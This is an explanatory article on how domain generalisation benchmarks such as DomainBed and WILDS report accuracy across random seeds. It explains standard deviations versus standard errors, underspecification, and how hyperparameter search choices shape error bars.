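# Standard errors across seeds in domain generalisation benchmarks

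## How a domain generalisation benchmark produces a number

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it predicts well on a new source that supplied no training data. Each source, such as a hospital, a camera or a style of drawing, is called a domain. The domains in a dataset share one task, such as finding tumour tissue or naming the animal in a photograph, but their distributions differ, for example in the stain on the slides, the background behind the animal and the frequency of each answer. A model that relies on such features may do well at the hospitals that supplied its training data and badly at a new one.

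In unsupervised domain adaptation, a related problem, the developer can train the model on unlabelled examples from the test domain. Domain generalisation doesn't allow this, so the only evidence of what may change in a new domain is how the training domains differ from one another.

Domain generalisation benchmarks are designed to measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples from domains absent from training. In-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on held-out examples from the training domains.

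The standard baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training: it pools the examples from all the training domains and minimises the average error on them, ignoring which domain each example came from. Most competing methods use the domain labels. CORAL, for instance, adds a penalty for differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's internal features.

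Training software sets some of the network's initial weights at random and shuffles the order of the examples. A number called the seed determines the outcome of both steps. One complete training of a model is called a run, and two runs that differ only in their seed will usually end with different accuracies. The developer also has to choose the hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that training does not adjust) and which checkpoint, or saved state of the model, to report. The rule for making both choices is called model selection.

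### One result, step by step

PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes and four styles: art, cartoons, photos and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, included it in DomainBed, their testbed for comparing methods. To test a method on sketches, the experimenter sets them aside and splits each of the other three styles, 80% for training and 20% for validation. The experimenter then trains 20 models on the three training portions, each starting from a network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection and using randomly drawn hyperparameters. The experimenter keeps the model that scores highest on the pooled validation images, and only then measures its accuracy on sketches.

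That gives one accuracy for one held-out style. The experimenter then repeats the procedure with photos, cartoons and art held out in turn, and averages the four accuracies. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did all of this three times, making every random choice anew, and reported the mean of the three averages, which was 85.7% for ERM. With twenty settings, four held-out styles and three repetitions, they trained 240 networks to get that figure.

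| Held-out style | ERM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 88.1 ± 0.1 | 87.7 ± 0.6 |
| Cartoon | 77.9 ± 1.3 | 79.2 ± 1.1 |
| Photo | 97.8 ± 0.0 | 97.6 ± 0.0 |
| Sketch | 79.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.7 |
| Average | 85.7 ± 0.5 | 86.0 ± 0.2 |

Results vary considerably across the domains in the average. ERM is 20 points more accurate on photos than on cartoons. CORAL leads ERM by 0.3 points on average, but it leads by 1.3 points on cartoons and trails by 0.4 on art.

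The figure also depends on the selection rule. Validation on the training domains, the rule just described, assumes that the new domain resembles the old ones. A second rule, leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, holds out each training domain in turn, picks the hyperparameters that do best on average across the held-out domains, and retrains on all the training domains. This lowers ERM's average on PACS to 83.3%. Oracle selection, which uses labelled data from the test domain, raises it to 87.1%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid benchmarking method, since a real user would have no such labels, and they limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test domain. The 3.8-point difference between these two averages for ERM is larger than the 3.2-point range across all nine methods in the study under the first rule.

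### DomainBed and WILDS

DomainBed began in 2020 with seven image datasets, nine methods and the three selection rules above. Two of the datasets are altered versions of handwritten digits. The others include photographs of wild animals from four camera locations, and DomainNet, which has 586,575 images in six styles. In every dataset, each domain serves in turn as the unseen one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the testbed because earlier papers had used different networks, datasets and tuning, so a better result could have come from any of these differences. Under the same conditions, no method beat ERM's average across the datasets by more than one point with any selection rule. With validation on the training domains, CORAL had the best average, 67.2%, against 67.0% for ERM. Later versions added methods, and *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) counts 14.

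WILDS takes its data from applications. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled datasets of satellite images, tissue slides, molecules, product reviews and computer code, among others, and the 2021 version has ten. Its splits are fixed: the same domains always serve for training and the same ones for testing. A separate OOD validation set, usually from domains that appear in neither, guides model selection. In Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, patches of tissue from three Dutch hospitals make up the training set, a fourth hospital supplies the validation set and a fifth the test set. The benchmark's designers chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. ERM reached 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. (For several other datasets the headline metric is performance on the worst-served group.)

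A drop of that size could occur because the fifth hospital's slides are harder to read. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving one of its ten slides into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, which suggests that much of the drop occurred because the training set had included no slides from that hospital.

A PACS score averages over four shifts, each with a different style held out, while a Camelyon17 score describes the shift to one hospital. Findings on model selection also differ between the benchmarks. In DomainBed, validation on the training domains generally did better than leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Koh and colleagues found that tuning on a separate OOD set worked as well as tuning on the training domains, or better. On Camelyon17, it gave 70.3%, compared with 65.8% when they tuned on patches from the training hospitals. They suggest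 that the number of domains may explain the disagreement, since WILDS datasets tend to have many domains and DomainBed datasets a few very dissimilar ones, but they leave the question open.

Both benchmarks are still in use. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the DomainBed procedure, averaging results over three seeds, and adds the camera-trap dataset from WILDS.

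### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Repeated runs give a list of accuracies, a₁ to aₙ. Three quantities describe how much they vary and what that variation implies for their mean. The mean itself is

ā = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n

and the standard deviation (SD) is

SD = √[ ((a₁ − ā)² + (a₂ − ā)² + … + (aₙ − ā)²) / (n − 1) ].

The SD measures the spread between individual runs, and so how far one more run would typically land from the average. Further runs estimate it better but do not make it smaller. The standard error (SE) measures the uncertainty of the mean:

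SE = SD / √n.

The SE contains a square root because the variances of independent runs add. If a single run has variance σ² (the square of the true SD), the sum of n independent runs has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The SE is the square root of this, σ/√n, so four times as many runs halve it.

*Error bars*, a University of Edinburgh note for machine learning students, recommends reporting the SD to show how much a future training run of the same method is likely to vary. The SE is the relevant figure for a claim about a method's average accuracy.

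A confidence interval turns the SE into a range:

ā ± t × SE,

where the multiplier t depends on the level of confidence and on the number of runs. The procedure behind a 95% interval covers the true mean in 95% of repetitions. With many runs t is close to 2, and with few it has to be larger. A range of one SE either side covers the true mean only about two times in three even when runs are plentiful, so a bare "± SE" is less than half as wide as a 95% interval.

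On Camelyon17, the SD is much larger than the SE. ERM's result there is reported as 70.3 (6.4), the mean and SD of ten runs that differed in initial weights and data order. A single run could easily land six points above or below 70.3. The SE of the mean is 6.4 / √10, or 2.0, which gives a 95% interval of about 66 to 75. A reader who mistook 6.4 for the SE and doubled it would get an interval of 57 to 83.

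### What the figure beside an accuracy means

WILDS reports SDs in parentheses and labels them as such in its captions. DomainBed reports SEs after the plus-minus sign, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain in their account of the experiments. ERM's 6.4 on Camelyon17 is therefore not directly comparable with its 0.5 on PACS, although it is about thirteen times as large. An SE of 0.5 over three repetitions corresponds to an SD of about 0.9, so the Camelyon17 results spread about seven times as widely as the PACS results. The ratio between the SEs, 2.0 and 0.5, is only four because WILDS averaged over more runs.

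Following the DomainBed procedure does not guarantee that the figure after the plus-minus sign is a standard error (SE). *Share First, Route What Remains* (Zhang, Liu and Chen, 2026) tests a new network design on five DomainBed datasets and reports the standard deviation (SD) over three runs after the sign. For the methods it compares against, it keeps whatever measure of variation came with the cited or reproduced results. The same sign can therefore stand for an SD beside the new method and an SE beside an old one in the same table. The main table reports no measure of variation, only averages such as 69.5% for the new design and 68.5% for its nearest rival.

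*One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026), which also follows DomainBed, calls its error figures confidence intervals. That name would fit an SE only after the multiplier had been applied. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) does compute 95% intervals, for the difference between two ways of choosing a checkpoint. It uses the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample from the completed runs, allowing the same run to be drawn more than once, and recalculates the result each time. The interval is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 such draws over 540 runs. The University of Edinburgh note warns students that papers are sometimes unclear about what their error bars report, as these examples show.

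Papers sometimes omit some or all of the standard errors when they reprint results. The 2021 conference version of DomainBed has slightly different results for PACS, with ERM at 85.5 ± 0.2 and CORAL at 86.2 ± 0.3. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) reprints them with a standard error for each held-out style but none for the average, which most readers would use to rank the methods. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints them with no standard errors.

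A reader can only roughly estimate the missing standard error of the average. If results for the four styles varied independently, it would be the square root of the sum of their squared SEs, divided by four. This gives 0.3 for the 2021 ERM results, compared with a published 0.2, and 0.4 for the 2020 results, compared with a published 0.5. Mismatches of this size are unsurprising with three repetitions, but they are as large as some differences between methods.

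Repeating experiments across seeds has become routine. *DSP-Reg* (2026) uses three random seeds "to ensure statistical significance". Three seeds give a mean and a first estimate of its standard error, but they cannot ensure that a difference is significant, because that depends on its size relative to the error.

The order of CORAL and ERM on PACS has changed between reports. CORAL led by 0.3 points in 2020 and by 0.7 in 2021. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) prints the 2021 figures next to its own reproductions, in which ERM leads by 1.2 points, scoring 84.1 ± 0.3 against 82.9 ± 1.1 for CORAL. Most results tables give only one such comparison, often without the errors. If a table lists method A at 86.0 and method B at 85.7, it is unclear what the difference shows about the two methods.

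## Why runs that agree on familiar data differ on new domains

Ten runs of ERM on Camelyon17 shared their training data, network and hyperparameters, yet their accuracies at the fifth hospital had an SD of 6.4 points. A common explanation for such a spread is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution.

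Suppose that cell shape and stain colour both predict whether a tissue patch contains tumour at three hospitals. A network trained on patches from these hospitals can rely on shape, colour or any mixture of the two and have about the same error, both in training and on held-out patches from the same hospitals. Two runs can end with different mixtures because they start from different random weights and see the examples in a different order. Their accuracies differ only when they are tested at a new hospital with a different stain, where shape still predicts tumour but colour is misleading.

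Very small differences at the start of training can change the network a run produces. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, multiplied a single weight by 1.001 early in training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After 128 epochs (passes through the training data), the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds.

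Models can also fail on new domains for a reason unrelated to the seed. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of skin photographs on which doctors had inked marks around suspicious lesions. The ink helps to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any model that predicts as accurately as possible there will use it. All the runs will then fail in the same way on photographs without ink. Mean accuracy drops but the SD between runs stays small, whereas underspecification makes the SD larger.

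### A model with two unknowns

D'Amour and colleagues also show the problem in a standard model of an epidemic, which has few enough parts to follow by hand. The disease has a transmission rate β, and an infected person stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. An infection that lasts ten days with β = 0.3 grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one that lasts two days with β = 0.7, so their early curves are identical. The curves separate later because each early case infects β × D people, which is 3 for the ten-day infection and 1.4 for the two-day one. The model predicts that 30% of the population will be ill at the peak of the ten-day infection and under 5% at the peak of the two-day one.

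In the paper's simulations, the starting value of D determined which pair of values the fitting procedure returned. Fits that matched the early data equally well predicted epidemic peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. The starting value is like a seed, and the later epidemic is like a new domain.

The paper derives a similar result for a simple neural network with random first-layer weights, in the limit of very large networks and datasets. Two such networks have the same in-distribution error, but for either one, some small shift in the inputs roughly triples its error and leaves the other's almost unchanged. The shift is constructed to harm a particular network, so the result shows that such shifts exist, but not that they are common in practice.

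### One hundred language models with the same test score

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) measured the effect with an unusually large number of runs. They took one pretrained copy of the language model BERT and fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) 100 times. The task was MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT and in the order of the training examples.

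On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They also made similar mistakes. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs, and for 72% of the pairs either all 100 models were right or all 100 were wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a dataset whose sentence pairs expose shortcuts. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that treats shared words as a sign of implication will predict that it does. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% across the models. The mean was 19%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the SD was 17 points.

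The spread varied with the type of sentence. On passive sentences where the same shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged only from 0% to 4%, because nearly every run failed. A small SD on a new domain therefore doesn't show that a method works there.

McCoy and colleagues think the variation probably reflects many local minima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights would improve. Training can end in any of them, and the initial weights and the order of the examples determine which one it reaches. To reduce the variation, McCoy and colleagues suggest using models with stronger built-in preferences among solutions or training sets that cover more kinds of sentence.

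Later work on the same 100 models supports this account. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues (2022) divided the models into those that did relatively well on the overlap pairs and those that failed badly. The two groups lay in separate basins of the training loss, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them.

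HANS is a harsher test than most domain generalisation benchmarks because it was designed so that shallow shortcuts could not solve it. The shifts in those benchmarks, such as a new hospital or camera, were not chosen to make the model fail.

### Image models and an unseen camera

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in image models. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger network, BiT, 30 times from a single checkpoint pretrained on the JFT-300M image collection. The BiT runs differed in seed and in the type of distribution used to initialise the new weights.

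The tests used ImageNet's validation photographs, copies of those photographs corrupted at the highest severity, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses.

| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
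| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

For ResNet-50, the SD on pixelated images is more than twenty times the SD on ordinary ones. The increase is much smaller on ObjectNet, where the SD is about twice as large as on ImageNet photographs of the same classes for ResNet-50 and five times as large for BiT. BiT has higher mean accuracy than ResNet-50 on every test. Its SD is lower on pixelated images but higher on images with changed contrast.

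Runs with nearly equal accuracy can give very different answers. On ObjectNet, pairs of ResNet-50 runs disagreed on an average of 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet photographs of the same classes. The standard deviation of the accuracies is only 0.2 points because the disagreements mostly cancel out.

Accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of which runs would do well on corrupted ones. For every corruption shown, the 95% interval for the correlation included zero. The rank correlation was somewhat stronger on ObjectNet, at 0.22 for ResNet-50 and 0.47 for BiT.

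Another of the paper's experiments is close in design to a domain generalisation benchmark. Ten models learned to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from four types of camera, and the test included a fifth type. The models differed only in their random initialisation at the fine-tuning stage, but their AUC varied more on the fifth camera than on the standard test set. AUC measures how well a model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones.

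D'Amour and colleagues tested whether the spread was larger on the new camera because it had fewer images (287, against 3,712 in the standard test set), and concluded that sample size did not easily explain it (one-sided p = 0.007). Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

### Ten seeds on Camelyon17

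Camelyon17 has the same structure, with hospitals in place of cameras. In the ten ERM runs by Koh and colleagues, the SD was 3.1 points at the fourth hospital, which supplied the validation set, compared with 6.4 at the fifth.

One response would be to train with ten seeds and keep the run with the best validation accuracy. How much this helps depends on r, the correlation across runs between accuracy on the validation domain and accuracy on the test domain. If both accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs lies on average 1.54 SDs above the validation mean, and its expected advantage on the test domain is

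gain ≈ 1.54 × r × SD on the test domain.

On Camelyon17 this would be about ten points if r were 1, and zero if r were 0. r is probably low, because validation accuracy can reveal a run's dependence on a feature only if that feature changes in the validation domain. A run that relies on stain colour could do well at the fourth hospital, if the stain there is close to those in the training set, and badly at the fifth, whose patches looked the most distinctive. The smaller SD at the fourth hospital fits this explanation, since it means the differences between runs affected accuracy less there.

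In-distribution validation can also fail to identify the models that do best on new domains. D'Amour and colleagues showed this with 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. The models differed in which genetic variants they used from groups of closely correlated ones, not in their random seeds. They did about equally well on held-out British data, but their performance varied much more on people outside the British group. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.135, so picking the best model on British data would have improved results elsewhere very little.

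Camelyon17 only partly fits the definition of underspecification, which requires runs to agree on familiar data. The runs also differed on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, where ERM's accuracy had an SD of 5.2 points. The selection rule may have contributed to this spread, because Koh and colleagues chose checkpoints by accuracy at the fourth hospital, and accuracy can fluctuate between checkpoints within a run.

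In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) avoided this complication by comparing models with the same in-distribution accuracy. They trained various image networks and simpler models from scratch on Camelyon17, using different seeds. Among the models that reached 95% accuracy on patches from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

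Seeds caused only part of this range. Miller and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, which would have reduced the spread by a factor of √10, or about three, if seeds had been the only cause. The results remained highly variable. The models also differed in architecture, and the data from the training hospitals evidently did not determine how a given architecture would behave at the new hospital. An error bar from ten seeds of one network does not cover this variation between architectures.

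They tried strong data augmentation and ImageNet pretraining as possible remedies. Augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, considerably reduced the variation in OOD accuracy but did not eliminate it. Pretraining did not strengthen the relationship between in-distribution and OOD accuracy.

### Separating real differences from test-set noise

Some of the spread between runs would appear even if every run were equally good, because a test set is a finite sample and each run gets some of the borderline examples right and others wrong more or less by chance. Jordan worked out how to separate this noise from differences in true accuracy, which is the accuracy a run would have on unlimited examples from the same distribution.

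Let m be the number of test examples and pᵢ the share of runs that get example i wrong. Across runs, the error on that example has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). If errors on different examples are independent, the variance of the test accuracy is the sum of these terms divided by m². A run that is truly better, however, makes fewer errors on many examples at once. Its errors move together, and this raises the variance above the independent level. The estimate of the variance in true accuracy is this excess, with a small correction:

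variance of true accuracy = m/(m − 1) × [ V − (1/m²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ],

where V is the variance between runs that the experimenter observes on the test set.

Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. After 64 epochs, the standard deviation (SD) of accuracy across runs was 0.149 percentage points. Independent errors alone would have produced an SD of 0.145, so the SD of true accuracy was only about 0.033. When training stopped after four epochs, the observed SD was 0.56 and independent errors alone would have produced 0.22, so the SD of true accuracy was 0.52.

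In a simpler check that led to the same conclusion, Jordan split the test set in half and picked the quarter of the 64-epoch runs that scored best on one half. On the other half, those runs scored only 0.02 points above average. Choosing a lucky seed would therefore have raised the reported score without improving the model.

For two-class tasks, the variance due to test-set noise can also be estimated without repeated runs. If true accuracy barely varies between runs, this variance is approximately the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. With an error rate of 10% and 10,000 examples, that gives an SD of 0.22 points. The formula assumes that, for example, about 30% of the images that 30% of runs label as cats are cats. This is approximately true on familiar data, where the formula's predictions were very accurate across 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10. It may not be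 true on a shifted test set.

Jordan then trained a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, 1,000 times on ImageNet and measured it on five test sets.

| Test set | Relation to the training data | SD of true accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | Same distribution | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | New sample, meant to match | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | Shifted | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | Shifted, many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
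| ImageNet-Sketch | Shifted, sketches | 0.257 |

On the ImageNet validation set, the observed SD was 0.118 points, so most of the spread was noise. True accuracy varied five to eight times as much on the shifted sets as on the validation set. Jordan calculates that a group of 50 runs will typically include two whose true accuracies on ImageNet-Sketch differ by more than a point. The differences on these shifted sets are still far smaller than those on Camelyon17. Jordan does not know why shifts increase the variance.

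For almost every pair of test sets, a run's accuracy on one explained less than 1% of the variance in accuracy on the other. The exception was ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, at 14%, or a correlation of about 0.37. At that correlation, the best of ten seeds on one set would be a little over half a standard deviation better than average on the other. Jordan suggests that the two are related because both contain many sketch-like images. A validation domain may therefore help identify good seeds if it resembles the test domain closely enough.

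Noise of this kind cannot explain the SD of 6.4 points on Camelyon17. Since pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is never more than 1/4, independent errors give an SD of at most 0.5/√m. An SD as large as 6.4 points would require a test set of about 61 patches or fewer, and Camelyon17 has 455,954 patches across its five hospitals. The ten runs really differed in how well they classified the fifth hospital's patches, although those patches come from only ten slides.

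Runs can differ in true accuracy even without a distribution shift. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a dataset of possible paraphrases, and tested them in-distribution. The SD of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one, whose fine-tuning is known to be unstable. A large spread on a new domain may therefore come partly from unstable training, and comparing it with the spread on familiar data helps to separate this from the effect of the shift.

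### Benchmarks on which runs agree

Koh and colleagues compared the variance of in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) performance across WILDS and found no general increase on new domains. The average SD was 2.6 points for OOD performance and 2.0 for in-distribution performance. These averages exclude Amazon and CivilComments, whose OOD scores vary more because they cover smaller subpopulations. Averaging the SDs in their results table gives even closer figures, roughly 2.2 and 2.1, if PovertyMap's correlation scores are treated as percentages.

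Camelyon17 and PovertyMap account for most of both averages. On the other six datasets, the OOD SD is between 0.1 and 1.9 points, and on three of them it is smaller than the in-distribution SD. Camelyon17 is therefore an extreme case, although it is the usual example of seed variance in WILDS.

Koh and colleagues suggest that WILDS may reduce underspecification by providing several training domains and a separate OOD validation set. A feature that happens to work at Camelyon17's three training hospitals is less likely to work across hundreds of sources. The SDs are broadly consistent with this. Py150, the dataset of computer code, has over 5,300 training repositories and an OOD SD of 0.1 points, and the molecule dataset has more than 40,000 training groups and an SD of 0.3. But these datasets also differ from Camelyon17 in task, model and metric, so we can't tell how much of the difference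 in SD is due to the number of domains.

Miller and colleagues found that in-distribution and OOD accuracy were closely related on many other shifts. On FMoW, the satellite dataset in WILDS, a straight line explained 98% of the variation in OOD accuracy among 162 models after both scales were transformed. For CIFAR-10 models on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of the test set, the figure was 99.7% across 1,060 models. Each point was a single model, not an average over seeds, so large seed effects would have scattered the points around the line.

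However, these models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and their accuracies varied widely. A seed effect of half a point would hardly show in such a plot, although it could reverse the order of two methods in a results table. The lines are good evidence against spreads like the one on Camelyon17, but they provide little evidence about the small differences that decide most rankings.

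Tabular data show a similar relationship. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 tasks, such as predicting hospital readmission or loan repayment. In-distribution and OOD accuracy had a correlation of 0.81. That figure combines easy and hard tasks, so it could be high even if runs on the same task disagreed.

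These results show that underspecification depends on the combination of dataset, model and shift. The SD on one benchmark is a poor guide to the SD on another, so experimenters have to measure it each time.

### Pretrained models since 2025

Many current systems start from a pretrained model, so their runs share most of their initial weights. In theory, this should make the runs differ less on new domains. Jordan cites an analysis by Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2024) of a simple classifier, in which runs without pretraining varied more on inputs unlike any in the training set because their behaviour there depended more on the initial weights. But BERT runs still diverged on HANS, and BiT runs on corrupted images, although both models were pretrained.

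Recent measurements of the spread between fine-tuning runs vary widely. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on designing teams of language-model agents, repeated its training three times from one checkpoint. Most SDs on its benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge were below 0.6 points, and the largest was 1.94. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) used five seeds and found much larger differences on some standard language tasks. On RTE, which also tests whether one sentence implies another, the variance was 18.2, or an SD of about 4.3 points.

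The spread can be larger still when there is little training data. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a model of images and text to new object-detection tasks from a few examples each. Across eight datasets, the SD over three seeds ranged from 12% to 43% of the mean score and averaged 28%. The dataset with the most test images had one of the highest relative SDs, and the one with the fewest had the lowest, so small test sets did not explain the spread.

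Model size may matter too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fine-tuned five models to read the fields on bank cheques. Across three seeds, the models with under a billion parameters varied more than those with at least two billion. The data split also changed with each seed, so the spread partly reflects differences in the training and test documents.

The usual error bar reflects only the limited number of test questions, so it can understate the uncertainty in these models' results. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one fine-tuning recipe on different seeds, with everything else fixed, including the test questions. The variation between runs was about twice as large as the usual error bar.

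These experiments show that pretraining does not guarantee agreement between runs. However, they used standard benchmarks or data similar to the training data, so they do not show whether the spread between runs on new domains has shrunk since the experiments on BERT and Camelyon17.

Le and Cao (2026) show the older pattern in small networks without pretraining. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, they trained ten networks with different seeds on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Accuracy had an SD of 0.057 points. They also measured certified robustness, the share of images for which software could prove that no change below a set size would alter the network's answer. Its mean was 54.3% and its SD was 28.9 points.

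The runs agreed closely in accuracy partly because Le and Cao stopped each one once it reached 99.4% on the test set. That does not explain the spread in robustness, which could not be predicted from accuracy. Robustness to small changes in familiar images is also a different property from accuracy on a new domain.

To test directly whether pretraining has reduced the spread, one could fine-tune a current model on Camelyon17 with at least ten seeds and compare its SDs at the fourth and fifth hospitals with the earlier 3.1 and 6.4 points.

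## What should change between repeated runs

An error bar covers only the variation from what changed between runs. ERM's SD of 6.4 points on Camelyon17 measures how much accuracy varies across retrainings of the same tuned model, so it leaves out any variation from tuning ERM again from scratch and ending up with a different learning rate.

*The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a paper from outside domain generalisation, shows how much the measured spread can depend on what changes between runs. It tests an evolutionary search that starts from an initial set of samples and calls a language model to help solve 120 tasks. The number of tasks solved had an SD of 0.19 across four repetitions from the same initial samples, and 2.24 across three repetitions with fresh initial samples, almost twelve times as large.

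### From the data split to the checkpoint

A DomainBed result depends on five choices that are at least partly random: the data split, the hyperparameters, the initial weights, the order of the examples and the checkpoint. In a pretrained network, only the new final layer starts from random weights. Training often also alters the images at random and switches off random parts of the network (dropout). The rule for selecting a checkpoint is fixed, but it compares validation accuracies that fluctuate, so luck affects which one it picks.

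What the spread between runs describes depends on which of these choices the experimenter varies.

| What changes between runs | What the spread describes |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order | How much one tuned model varies when someone retrains it |
| These and the data split | How much it also depends on which examples it learned from |
| These and the hyperparameter search | How much the result varies when someone repeats the whole procedure |
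| One source, with the rest fixed | How much that source contributes |

Varying only the initial weights and data order suits a reader who plans to use the published hyperparameters. It also provides a control, as the seed-only repetitions did in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. The spread across those runs shows how far scores move when the method stays the same, and a reader has to judge any claimed improvement against it. A reader who plans to tune a method on new data also needs to know how much the outcome of tuning varies.

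### Repeating the search or only the training

In each of DomainBed's three repetitions, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 new hyperparameter settings for every method and test domain, along with new initial weights and data splits. The first version required training 45,900 networks, including the extra ones needed for leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.

"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" repeats its entire study with new hyperparameters, weight initialisations and dataset splits, because earlier papers often reported error bars across seeds but ignored the randomness in model selection. The paper considers this omission acceptable when comparing the best result of each method, but it leaves open whether method A beat method B only because the random hyperparameter search for A was lucky.

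One of their results shows how much selection can add to the spread. Colored MNIST is an altered digit dataset in which the relationship between colour and label changes from domain to domain. C-DANN, which trains a network to hide which domain an example came from, scored 51.9 ± 0.1 on this dataset with validation on the training domains and 31.1 ± 8.5 with leave-one-domain-out cross-validation. Both validation methods used the same random searches, so the difference came from the settings selected. Changing only the seed, with the settings fixed, would probably have missed much of this variation.

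WILDS uses less compute by keeping the tuned hyperparameters fixed and generally changing only the seed. After tuning, ten repetitions require only ten more runs, so it is easier to do enough of them to measure the SD well. However, the SD then excludes variation caused by chance in the tuning.

Leaving hyperparameter tuning out of the repeated runs may matter. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2021) found that minor hyperparameter changes improved the WILDS baselines by a relatively large margin, mainly on FMoW, the satellite dataset. The SD across seeds does not show that such an improvement is available. On iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, the paper found only a weak correlation between validation and test performance. Another round of tuning there could easily choose settings that look equally good in validation but do better or worse on the test cameras.

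### Smaller searches in later papers

Few researchers have enough compute to run the full DomainBed procedure for every new method, and later papers have reduced it in different ways. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) keeps the 20 settings but runs the search only twice. With two results, the standard error is half the difference between them, so it will be very small if the two results happen to be close.

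In *PGrad*, Wang, Grigsby and Qi (2023) tested a method that changes the direction of weight updates. They drew two hyperparameter settings per search and repeated the search three times. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained six networks for each test domain, with hyperparameters from a smaller range than DomainBed's. They reported the average over all six and used validation accuracy only to pick a checkpoint within each run.

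| Work | Settings per search | Searches | Networks per test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 20 | 3 | 60 |
| *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Arpit and colleagues | 6, all averaged | None | 6 |

The last two rows use the same number of networks but measure different things. Picking the better of two settings three times estimates how well a method does with light tuning, while averaging six settings estimates how well it does with a typical setting. DomainBed estimates the accuracy of the setting that validation ranks best out of 20, which should be higher if validation is a useful guide. On PACS, ERM scored 84.4 ± 0.8 in the experiments by Arpit and colleagues and 85.7 ± 0.5 in DomainBed, although the two protocols also differ in other ways.

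A smaller search can also move some of the chance variation to an earlier stage, which the error bar does not cover. Wang and colleagues narrowed the ranges because two draws would have covered a wide range poorly. They fixed the learning rates and, on most datasets, the batch size, so that only dropout and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) varied. They had found that one of the fixed learning rates worked well on every dataset, and their error bars do not reflect the uncertainty in that choice.

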